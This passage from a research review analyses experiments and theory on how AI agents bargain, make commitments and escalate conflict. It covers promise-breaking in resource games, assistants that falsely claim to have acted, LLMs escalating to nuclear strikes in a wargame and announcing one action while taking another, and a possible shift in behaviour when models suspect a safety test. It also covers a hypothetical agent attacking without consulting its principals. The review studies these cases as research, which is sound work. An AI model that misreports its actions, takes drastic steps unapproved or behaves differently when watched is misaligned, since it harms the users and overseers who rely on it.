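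Agents also sometimes fail to keep an agreement because they forget it. Yao and colleagues used another language model to label what went wrong in their resource game. According to these labels, an agent had abandoned an agreement in 41.7 percent of the rounds in which orders exceeded supply. Some agents worked out a new allocation in their private notes without mentioning the one they had just proposed. Others noticed a more rewarding option and switched to it. A written record might be enough to prevent forgetting, but agents that switch for a larger reward need a reason to keep the agreement.

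A promise can also be impossible to keep from the start. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that offer to do something later although they have no way of doing it. For example, a chatbot might promise a reminder for tomorrow when it won't run again until the user writes. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made such promises or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9 percent of responses when they had no tools and no information about their limits. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4 percent.

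Tang and colleagues studied requests from users, not negotiations. But a seller's agent could make the same mistake by promising to hold a price until Friday when nothing will make it run on Friday. Whether an agent can keep such a promise depends on its tools and settings, so a counterpart that could inspect these would know in advance. Telling the smaller models about their limits nearly halved the failures when they had no way to do what users asked. The warning made no difference when they had a scheduling tool, because they still promised reminders without setting them.

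### Contracts enforced by code

If agents can't rely on each other's promises, enforceable contracts might help. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they may need each other's help to reach the goal. Each player gets 20 points for reaching it and 5 for every chip left over.

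In the main version, a player can promise to pay for some of its partner's later steps, but nothing forces it to do so. Six models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. On average, agents did not make 32 percent of the payments they had promised, either by choice or because they ran out of chips. The figure was 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 percent for the small Qwen-3-30B.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a program transferred the promised chips automatically, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero. This raised the average joint reward from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model read the negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered it. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the results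 were as follows:

| Contract | Both players reach the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Ordinary language | 46% |
| Enforced by code | 79% |

Agents with contracts in ordinary language did worse than agents with no contract. Under both kinds of contract, the agents covered an average of about 2.6 of the 4 squares they needed between them, so they still had to help each other in other ways. But agents with an ordinary-language contract in effect treated it as complete. They proposed only 1.4 further arrangements per game, compared with 3.0 for agents whose contract was enforced by code. When they turned down a trade, they cited the contract as the reason 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for agents with code-enforced contracts.

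On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, code-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 percent. The stronger player did not gain significantly, although it could have asked for more in return for its help. But the same models could bargain hard. When contracts transferred points instead of chips, only one player received any points on 39 percent of these boards. Take-it-or-leave-it demands brought the stronger player an average net gain of 7.4 points in the contract.

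Most of these results come from one run per board, and every model negotiated with a copy of itself. The results support the idea that enforceable promises solve a commitment problem, as in the three-year data centre dispute. But a contract takes effect only when both sides accept it, so two contracts can't conflict. CT-Bench doesn't show what would happen if each agent could bind itself to a demand before the talks, which is when incompatible commitments are a danger.

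### A simulated nuclear crisis

Threats were rare in these economic games. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model that labelled the conversations found threatening language in only 2.4 percent of rounds. But threats were common in simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

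On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the next turn. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not the numbers that ranked them. At nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would make an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model would know it was an accident.

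Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, though models that were losing sometimes fought less intensely. The most accommodating action they took was to return all forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 percent of decisions.

In 95 percent of games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher, which Payne reports as actual use of nuclear weapons. This figure may be slightly too high, because it includes two actions above the tactical threshold that are threats to attack cities. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, in 95 percent of games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

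The models behaved quite differently from one another. The wins in this table leave out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that roughly matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached the tactical nuclear threshold | 86% | 64% | 79% |

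Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but it often went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game and won most of them. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its threats just before GPT-5.2 attacked and won.

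### Did threats and credibility make things worse?

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them, and either escalated or stayed at the same level after the rest. Payne's count doesn't separate these last two responses, so we can't tell from it how often threats provoked escalation. To know whether threats made any difference, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

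GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them, which gave its opponents good reason to ignore them. Claude made far fewer threats and acted on them more consistently, but its threats worked only slightly more often, 29 percent of the time compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.2. None of the threats bound the model that made it, so none was a commitment in Schelling's sense.

Payne also argues that conflict speeds up when both sides find each other credible. The evidence is a single game between two copies of Claude, which reached the nuclear levels on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, yet their game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signals. Two copies of Gemini did not find each other very credible and reached the nuclear levels on turn 1. With one game per pair, and a different scenario for some of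 them, the pattern could easily be due to something else. The effect seems more likely to depend on what each side believes the other will do. GPT-5.2 was credible mainly as a restrained opponent, and other models took advantage of its restraint.

### How much of the escalation came from the game?

The rules of Payne's game gave models a strong reason not to concede. On each turn, the side that had escalated further took territory from the other in proportion to the difference. A side won outright if it got far enough ahead. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths and ruined cities didn't reduce the winner's territory. A concession usually lost more territory than standing still, so a model trying to win had little reason to concede unless it expected the opponent to concede too.

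The two sides also couldn't end the game by agreeing on how to divide the territory, though they could propose a ceasefire. A contest over territory in which every gain for one side is a loss for the other has no bargaining range, unlike the data centre dispute. The game can therefore show how models pursue victory, but not whether they would reject a deal that benefited both sides.

The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models were told that backing down would cost them their allies. In another, they were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant total annihilation. One of the two leaders had a reputation for dramatic gestures and a high tolerance for risk. The models often referred to these instructions in their reasoning. For instance, Claude wrote, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now."

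Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in the scenario that rewarded striking first, reasoning that time was running out to act before the opponent did. This resembles the reasoning of Fearon's gunslingers, and it doesn't require any wish to do harm.

Payne anticipates the objection that the set-up determined the results. All three models received the same descriptions and played both sides, yet they behaved differently, which is a good reason to think the differences came from the models. The argument is weaker for behavior the models shared, such as their refusal to concede.

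Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour dramatically, but the scenarios with deadlines also involved threats to the government's survival or a prize for whoever was ahead at the end. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation until defeat was otherwise certain, but couldn't check this without knowing how OpenAI had trained the model. If Payne is right, a safety test without a deadline could make a model look more restrained than it is.

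A model may also realise that a crisis is fictional. It might then play a ruthless leader because the story seems to call for one, or behave better than it otherwise would because it suspects a safety test. Payne didn't measure this, and we can't tell from the models' written reasoning, because a model playing a part would write its reasoning in character too.

Earlier wargames found similar tendencies. In experiments from 2024 that Payne cites, several older models escalated simplified conflicts, and models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's own experiment had no human players, so it can't show how people would have responded to the same rules. Its 21 games are also too few to estimate rates precisely, and developers have since replaced all three models. Newer work covers a wider range of situations. *The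 Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, includes arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation, so rivals in some of its scenarios can gain from an agreement.

### Telling errors from preferences and commitments

Some of the escalation in Payne's games happened because models misjudged their opponents. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Overall, GPT-5.2 underestimated how far its opponents would escalate, while Gemini overestimated it. Either mistake can make a crisis worse, because an agent may push too far if it expects too little resistance, or attack first if it expects an attack.

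The game did not measure spite. Models gained territory by choosing a nuclear strike, so we can't tell from that choice whether they valued the damage. To find out, researchers could add the test described earlier, in which an agent can secretly harm its counterpart at a loss to itself.

The models often reasoned as if they had staked their reputations. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that if it backed down, every rival would see that pressure could defeat it. But the rivals watching Claude existed only in the instructions, unlike the members that Schelling's union leaders must answer to. Removing these rivals from the scenario would show how much the refusal to concede depended on them.

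Such a game would test bargaining better if researchers deducted each side's damage from its score and let the two sides end the crisis by agreeing on a border. If models then made deals, the original scoring would explain much of their refusal to concede. If they still fought, researchers could show both sides a border that would leave each better off than fighting, and ask them to choose again. A model that had overlooked the deal should take it. One that still refused might have a conflict-prone preference, or might be protecting a reputation that it thought would matter later.

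Researchers could also let each side publicly commit to a minimum share before the talks begin, with no way to back out. They could then measure how often models commit, whether they first check what the other side has done, and whether they ask for terms that provide for a clash between the two commitments. CT-Bench already has code to enforce promises, but it would need a version in which one player can make a binding demand without the other's consent.

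## Would agents that do what their principals want avoid such conflicts?

Some of the escalation in Payne's wargames came from models following their instructions. If a government wants a war, an AI system that does what the government wants will help fight that war, and only a change in the government's motives would prevent this. AI designers can do more about conflicts that the principals don't want.

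Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, call a conflict unendorsed if it results from decisions that none of the principals would approve after proper reflection. The relevant judgement is the one a principal would have made when it deployed the agent, because the agent may later change what the principal wants. For example, A might send its managers daily reports on every hostile move by B's company. After a year, the managers may welcome a fight that they would have rejected at the start, but the fight would still be unendorsed. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, also warns that AI systems can shift the preferences by which people judge them, and argues for fixing the standard in advance. Otherwise, people could call almost any bad result misalignment in hindsight.

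A conflict can be costly without being unendorsed. In the earlier example of private information, A gambled on a low offer that had a 10 percent chance of starting a fight. If A's company would have approved that gamble, the fight isn't unendorsed, even though both companies would have done better with an even split. Clifton and colleagues concede that their definition is vague because it is hard to say what counts as proper reflection.

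Clifton and colleagues question whether intent alignment would prevent all unendorsed conflict and whether it is the only way to reduce it. If both were true, research aimed specifically at conflict would be redundant.

### How a loyal agent could start an unwanted fight

An intent-aligned agent should normally ask its principal before doing anything drastic, but it may not have time. Suppose that at 3 a.m., A sees B's company cutting the power to some of the shared machines and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that this is the start of a seizure. If A waits for its managers to wake up and the seizure is real, its company gets nothing. If it is a false alarm, the talks continue and the company gets 50 units. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 units, less than the 20 A expects from fighting now, so A attacks. A's managers knew that B's company had planned repairs for that night, so they would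 have put the chance of a seizure at 10 percent, which makes waiting worth 45 units.

Clifton describes a military version in which leaders delegate decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are extremely competent at handling conflict. The systems recommend hair-trigger commitments and sincerely persuade the leaders that these are safe. When something triggers the commitments, the war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* similarly argues that agents serving people with conflicting aims could act long before any existing human process resolved the conflict.

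One objection is that leaders wouldn't give so much power to systems that couldn't foresee a catastrophe. Clifton replies that leaders might assume a system that outperforms people in many fields must also be better at this, and that competition might rush them into deploying it. Even if they could take back control during the war, they might think they would lose if they did.

Consultation also fails if the principal gives a biased answer. Suppose A's managers mistakenly assume that anything B's company gains is their loss, so they rate deals as worse the more B's company gets. A infers that they have a spite weight of 0.5 and would rather fight than accept less than 40 units. A asks them about an offer of 35, and they tell it to refuse. After the fight, they realise they never cared what B's company got and that refusing lost them 15 units on average.

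An agent can also inherit a careless commitment. Suppose A's board hears that whoever commits first gets the better deal, so it installs a program that prevents A from accepting less than 60 units and that nobody can change for a year. B's board does the same that afternoon, before it learns of A's commitment. Both agents see the problem, and they and their boards would now prefer to split the units evenly. But the programs block every deal, so the companies end up in a fight that neither board would have risked if it had thought for another day.

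Human governments have come close to this kind of disaster. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, points out that the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet came to the brink of it in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both would probably have preferred complete surrender to total nuclear war. Torges argues that aligning each AI system with its developer would be enough to prevent conflict only if the systems had identical goals and both knew it.

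### Does alignment bring the ability to cooperate?

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proves that principals can lose almost everything even when each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and makes no mistakes. In a variant of the sabotage game, for example, each company gets 50 units if both agents honour the deal and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, its company gets 51 and the other gets nothing. Each agent gets its company one more unit by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and each company gets 1 unit instead of 50. The paper also shows that a similar loss is possible even when the two agents' preferences are almost identical to each other, if they have enough actions to choose from.

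This doesn't settle whether aligned AI systems would fight. Sourbut and colleagues also showed that agents perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly able to cooperate reach an outcome that can't be improved for one principal without making another worse off. In the sabotage game, for example, agents that could make binding promises would both honour the deal. Clifton and colleagues therefore make the stronger claim that alignment may not be enough to prevent conflict, even when combined with the abilities that aligned systems are likely to have.

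The size of the gap probably depends on how complicated the dispute is. In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues found that alignment affected the principals' results more than capabilities did, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. But they proved that in some games, perfectly rational agents get the best possible result while agents that make slight errors can end up with almost the worst. Anthropic has a similar concern that individually harmless quirks might compound across groups of agents into results that nobody wants.

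Torges doubts that even superintelligence would guarantee success. Two agents that start with different assumptions can interpret the same threat differently, one as serious and the other as a bluff. In machine learning, such assumptions may depend on accidents of training, such as which opponents an agent met. The agents could look for a neutral way to settle their differences, but each method would favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the method too.

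### What could still help if alignment failed?

A developer that fails to give a system the right goal may still influence how the system treats others. As noted earlier, agents can become spiteful if a developer keeps only the higher-scoring of two. An assistant that competes for user ratings may end up wanting to help users or just to look helpful, but either way it does better by lowering its rival's ratings. If the developer stops comparing the assistants, this pressure toward spite disappears, whatever their goals.

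Clifton and colleagues suggest that broad changes like this could make a misaligned system less spiteful or risk-seeking, if they take effect before the system starts behaving well only because training rewards it. Such changes wouldn't make the system safe, but they might prevent outcomes worse than extinction, which a war between misaligned systems could cause.

The argument is weaker for inflexible commitments. To avoid them, a system needs good judgement about when to bind itself and what should happen in a clash. A developer who can't control the system's goals will probably find it harder to instil such detailed habits than a general lack of spite. Making AI systems better at avoiding conflict with each other may also make misaligned systems better at working together against people, a downside that Clifton and colleagues acknowledge but don't analyse.

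### Could we leave the problem to later systems?

In the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (AXRP, 2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that people can mostly leave it to sufficiently capable AI systems to coordinate with each other. He saw no strong reason to expect systems at or above the human level to make obvious coordination mistakes. He said that geopolitics is hard, but there are fewer wars than there were a few hundred years ago, and the trends that reduced conflict could continue. He had seen arguments that alignment might be incredibly difficult, but none as convincing about coordination.

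Capable assistants could plausibly have prevented all three disasters described above. One could have told A about the planned repairs, another could have pointed out the managers' bias, and a third could have warned the boards that their rivals might also be about to commit. *The Metasophist's AI and the Probability of Conflict* is also fairly optimistic, concluding that aligned AGI wouldn't greatly increase the probability of conflict between a dominant state and a challenger that each want as much relative power as possible.

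Clifton agrees with Ngo that much of the thinking can wait for better assistants, and that less of the effort to reduce existential risk should go to cooperation than to alignment in general. But someone still has to decide which questions to ask the assistants and which commitments to make on their advice. Some of these problems differ from those of human geopolitics, and Clifton sees little reason to expect the first powerful systems and their overseers to think clearly about them without earlier research. If people lose control of AI systems early on, they may not be able to delegate the work at all.

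The reply is most convincing for choices that can't be undone. In the three-year dispute, for example, A could prevent a fight by proving that it would keep its promises. But suppose its company has built its defences around a system that outsiders can't inspect, and replacing the system would leave the machines unprotected for weeks. An adviser who arrives in the second year can explain what the company should have built, but only after the fight. States also learned to avoid wars partly by surviving earlier ones, which isn't a safe way to learn if the first war between AI systems could be too destructive to recover from.

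How much work to do now therefore depends on whether good advice arrives before the binding decisions. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the AI safety researcher known as davidad puts the chance of doom below 5 percent. Even so, davidad lists a clash between two strong but violent coalitions as one of five remaining dangers.

### Are developers better placed to agree?

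Torges argues that developers may find it easier to coordinate than the systems they build, because they know less about who would gain. In the earlier example comparing two standards of fairness, one company had no use for more than 60 units. The Nash solution gave each company 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave that company 44 and the other 56. If the companies choose standards before they know which position they will be in, and each position is equally likely, each company expects 50 units if they both choose Nash and (56 + 44) / 2 = 50 if they both choose Kalai–Smorodinsky. If they choose different standards, they fight half the time and expect only 32 and 35 units. Both companies therefore do better by choosing the same standard, and neither has a reason to prefer one standard over the other.

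Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding losses than about making equivalent gains, which should make developers keener to prevent a catastrophe than to win a slightly better deal. Developers may also not know what the best possible deal is, which would give them less reason to hold out for it.

This advantage shrinks as developers learn more. If one company becomes 80 percent sure that it will be the one that can use all the units, it expects 53.6 units under Kalai–Smorodinsky and its rival expects 46.4, so they disagree again. Good AI advisers could make the advantage shrink faster by working out which standard favours whom. The best time to agree may therefore be before developers have the assistants that sceptics want to wait for, although an early agreement is more likely to contain mistakes.

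Even developers who understand the problem might fail to agree on compatible approaches. In Torges's simple model, coordination is easy if one developer chooses first, because the other does best to follow. If they choose at the same time, as they might in a close race, they could choose incompatible approaches. If they release a series of systems, each developer may put up with some failures in the hope that the other will adapt. Coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, but that developer might become too powerful to need a deal.

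Developers could also end up with compatible systems by accident. They might fix failures one release at a time, or all buy the same bargaining software from another company. Systems that start as near copies may already share a standard of fairness, but Clifton notes that each principal may adjust its own system to bargain on its behalf.

Torges compares separately trained agents to people who grew up in different cultures. In a 2005 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, average offers in the ultimatum game were usually between 42 and 48 percent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies have found that people cooperate less with players from other cultures than with players from their own. Torges considers this only weak evidence for a clash of standards, since the cause may be distrust of strangers.

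### Compatible systems or one joint system

Developers who want to prevent such clashes could keep their systems separate but make them compatible. They currently can't write a standard of fairness directly into a neural network, so Torges suggests coordinating how they train their systems. They could reward the same compromises, for example, or give human raters the same instructions for judging behaviour in negotiations. They could also let their systems practise against each other before release. Requiring every new system to be tested against existing ones would push later developers to adapt their systems to the first one, but it would also give each developer a reason to rush to be first.

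Alternatively, the developers could build one system together. Torges thinks this would be better for the world, since there would be no separate systems to bargain with each other. It would also reduce the pressure to race and make it harder for developers to back out. But they would first have to agree on what the system should do when their goals conflict, and on how to divide ownership. In the data centre dispute, the companies would replace A and B with a single agent that both trusted to divide the units.

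Developers may still prefer to build separate systems that share a standard, because this is easier to arrange than a joint project. Once two systems share a standard, neither developer gains by abandoning it, so the agreement needs little enforcement. A joint project requires two organisations to work together for years, and rival national projects may refuse. Torges knew of no case in which organisations had merged or built a single system just to solve a coordination problem. Concorde and the physics laboratory CERN were joint projects, but mainly because of their cost.

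Torges expects a joint system to be most likely if there are few developers, none of them is a government, and they understand the stakes. Competition law might restrict either kind of agreement between companies, and Torges leaves open how much coordination it would allow.

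## Can commitments be designed so that a clash does less harm?

Companies that can't agree on a joint system, or even on a standard of fairness, may still agree that their agents shouldn't wreck the data centre. Suppose agents A and B each lock in a demand for 60 of 100 units. Instead of fighting, they could let a neutral firm draw lots between them. The firm would take 10 units as its fee and the winner would get the other 90, so each agent would expect 45 units instead of the 20 it would expect from a fight.

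In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) imagine principals who jointly change the instructions of the representatives that bargain for them. The change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if it leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The principals therefore don't have to estimate how likely a clash is. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to an outsider who chooses the rules for other people's dispute, which could help a platform that hosts negotiations between AI agents.

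With a lottery clause, each agent can keep its demand and its standard of fairness, as long as both prefer the lottery to a fight. By contrast, in the earlier clash between demands for 56 and 50 units, agents with norm-adaptive policies could agree only if one of them accepted the other's standard. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a rough historical precedent.

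### How a renegotiation program works

An agent can build such a clause into the program that makes its demands. Suppose A's program demands 60 units and has a clause that proposes the lottery. When it meets B's program, it does the following:

1. It checks whether B's program also has a renegotiation clause. If not, it insists on 60 units as before.
2. If B's program has one, it works out what the two programs would do without their clauses. If their demands are compatible, it carries out the deal.
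3. If the demands clash, it compares the outcomes that the two clauses propose. If both propose the same lottery, A takes part in it. Otherwise the agents fight.

The fallback can itself be a conflict. In an example from DiGiovanni, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both systems' commitments include a suitable clause, they fall back to a struggle for control without the device, which both prefer to the device being triggered.

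A renegotiation program keeps its initial demand, unlike a program that backs down after a clash. It can also refuse to renegotiate with a counterpart that raises its demand in response to the renegotiation clause. To enforce this, system A has to verify what system B's program would have demanded if A's program had no such clause.

### What the clause can guarantee

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked whether agents would each choose such a clause for their own benefit. In their model, the agents can read each other's programs but must submit them at the same time. Each submits the program that seems best given its possibly mistaken beliefs about the other.

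An agent can add a clause to its commitment that replaces a clash with a better outcome if its counterpart has a matching clause, and changes nothing otherwise. Research has found that an agent never expects to lose by adding such a clause, provided it is certain that its counterpart won't treat it worse for having one.

But the clauses have to match. If A proposes a lottery with even odds and B proposes one that B wins 60 percent of the time, they still fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce it by letting each clause list many acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the counterpart's list. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap that they can't improve for one agent without making it worse for the other.

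Under their assumptions, agents have no reason to leave out a certain minimum, called the Pareto meet minimum. It gives each agent the least that it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one agent without a loss to the other. They illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting:

| | Value to the first principal | Value to the second principal |
|---|---|---|
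| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No meeting | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting. Slots 1 and 2 are the efficient outcomes, and each principal gets 1 point from the one it likes less. The guarantee is therefore 1 point each, which slot 3 provides. Neither side gets more from slot 3 than from giving way completely, so offering it as a fallback shouldn't encourage stubbornness. But slot 3 is worth only 2 points in total, compared with 4 for slot 1 or 2, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that some agents won't agree to anything better than the guarantee.

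The guarantee doesn't help in the data centre dispute. An efficient deal could give one agent all 100 units, leaving the other with nothing, so the guaranteed minimum is zero, which is less than the 20 units each agent gets from a fight. The guarantee matters when a fight is worse than complete surrender, as Torges thinks total nuclear war would have been for the American and Soviet governments.

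The proof also assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. The assumption about punishment may not hold because, as DiGiovanni notes, agents might rely on crude signals, such as whether a counterpart uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against any that do. The published program is also flawed because it offers the minimum even to a counterpart that renegotiates aggressively, so being aggressive carries little risk. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would fix this but had not yet checked the formal argument.

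### A softer clash can cause more clashes

An SPI makes everyone better off if they keep their original strategies, but agents that know about it may choose different ones. The lottery clause changes the lock-in game as follows, with A's units first:

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A locks in 60 | 60, 40 | 45, 45 |

In the original mixed equilibrium, each agent locked in one time in three and expected 46.7 units. If both kept locking in at that rate, the clause would raise their expected payoff to 49.4 units each. But with the clause, A does better by locking in whether or not B does. A gets 60 units rather than 50 if B doesn't lock in, and 45 rather than 40 if B does. The same is true for B, so both lock in every time and get 45 units each, 1.7 fewer than they expected without the clause.

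Economists call this moral hazard: people take more risks when they are insured against the consequences. A smaller improvement in the outcome of a clash can do harm too. The next table shows the symmetric equilibrium for different outcomes:

| Units each agent expects from a clash | How often each agent locks in | Units each agent expects overall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (a fight) | One time in three | 46.7 |
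| 30 | Half the time | 45 |
| 40 | Every time | 40 |
| 45 | Every time | 45 |
| 50 | Every time | 50 |

If the agents respond in this way, the lottery is an improvement only if it wastes less than about 6.7 units. The clause looks better if the agents would otherwise have clashed more often than in equilibrium. A lottery worth 45 units to each agent beats the original game if they would have fought more than one time in six. If both were overconfident and would certainly have fought, the lottery leaves each 25 units better off.

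B might therefore agree to a clause only if agreeing won't lead A to demand more. DiGiovanni describes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, A's demand is the same as it would have been if B had refused the clause. Under foreknowledge independence, A's demand is the same as it would have been if A had known, before choosing its demand, that B would refuse.

The agents in the example satisfy participation independence, because each has locked in 60 units whether or not the other's program turns out to have the clause. But they violate foreknowledge independence, because an agent that knew there would be no lottery would have locked in only a third of the time.

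In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make each agent want the clause, but in this example they aren't enough to make the agents better off. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether counterparts would insist on foreknowledge independence. Foreknowledge independence also keeps an agent's demands from rising against counterparts that have no clause, so real fights with them don't become more likely.

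### Keeping the original incentives

The companies could try to make their agents value the lottery as little as a fight. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, principals can tell their representatives to value outcomes differently than the principals do. If both companies tell their agents to value the lottery at only 20 units, the agents face the original incentives and should still lock in a third of the time. Each company then gets the 49.4 units. But because the companies know that a clash now does them less harm, they may choose more aggressive agents to begin with.

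Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for agreements that raise agents' payoffs without changing their incentives. Such an agreement can add a fixed amount to all of an agent's payoffs or rescale them, for example by moving each payoff a tenth of the way towards the agent's best one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that agents will play the changed game as they would have played the original.

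A and B can't achieve this in the lock-in game just by paying each other. Every outcome except a clash already uses all 100 units, so any change that helps one agent hurts the other. The clash is the only outcome they could improve for both, and improving it would make locking in more attractive.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is to sell the savings to an outsider. Before the talks, A and B sell a contract that pays its holder 60 units if their demands clash. If they do, A and B keep the machines running, take 20 units each and give the other 60 to the holder. A clash still leaves them as badly off as a fight would, so they have no reason to lock in more often. A buyer who expects a clash one time in nine would value the contract at 60/9, or about 6.7 units. If A and B sell it for that and split the proceeds equally, each expects 46.7 + 3.3 = 50 units, as much as if they never clashed.

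For this to work, the buyer can't influence the talks. A and B also can't make other commitments before the sale, since they could use them to raise the price by making a clash more likely. The price has to stay secret until the talks end, or each agent could learn from it what the buyer expects the other to do. If nobody wants to buy the contract, two pairs of agents in unrelated disputes could swap contracts. It is harder to see how the scheme would work if the agents were fighting over something they couldn't hand to an outsider, such as control of a government.

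To find out how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes, from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made SPIs of this kind substantially more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make the players disagree more about which SPI to choose, since each could claim more of the gains. The players then have a new bargaining problem, but if they fail to solve it, they can still play the original game.

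### Drawing threats away with a surrogate goal

An agent can also make conflict less harmful by changing what others threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goals" in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave the local market. She tells Bob's AI agent that if he stays, she will spend $100 on negative advertising about his business. Bob could prepare for this by making his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is just as likely to get her way, at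 the same cost to her, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

Suppose the agent refuses three threats in ten and the advertising would cost Bob $1,000. The surrogate goal then saves him $300 per threat on average and leaves Alice no worse off. Bob could instead have his agent refuse every threat, but that would make Alice worse off, and she might carry out her threats anyway. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to work out how much she could have gained by threatening him.

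If both threats cost Alice the same, she has no particular reason to switch to the surrogate, so DiGiovanni suggests making it slightly cheaper. For instance, Bob's agent could respond to a threat to burn $90 exactly as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertising.

This discount weakens Bob's position a little. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) estimates the effect using the Nash bargaining solution. If carrying out a threat costs the target $T$ and the threatener $C$, and $\alpha$ measures how credible the threat is, the target pays the amount $R$ that maximises

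$$(\alpha T - R)(\alpha C + R), \quad \text{which gives} \quad R = \frac{\alpha (T - C)}{2}$$

If the threat is fully credible, Bob's agent would pay $450 to avoid $1,000 of damage when the threat costs Alice $100, and $455 when it costs her $90. The extra $5 is a small amount to pay for protection from the advertising.

In practice, the right discount may be hard to choose because, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. If Bob makes the discount too small, Alice may still threaten to advertise, but if he makes it too large, she may make threats she wouldn't otherwise have made. Threats can also differ in legal risk as well as in the amount of money involved. A firm that spreads false rumours risks a lawsuit, while one that burns its own money may not.

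### Can language models adopt a surrogate goal?

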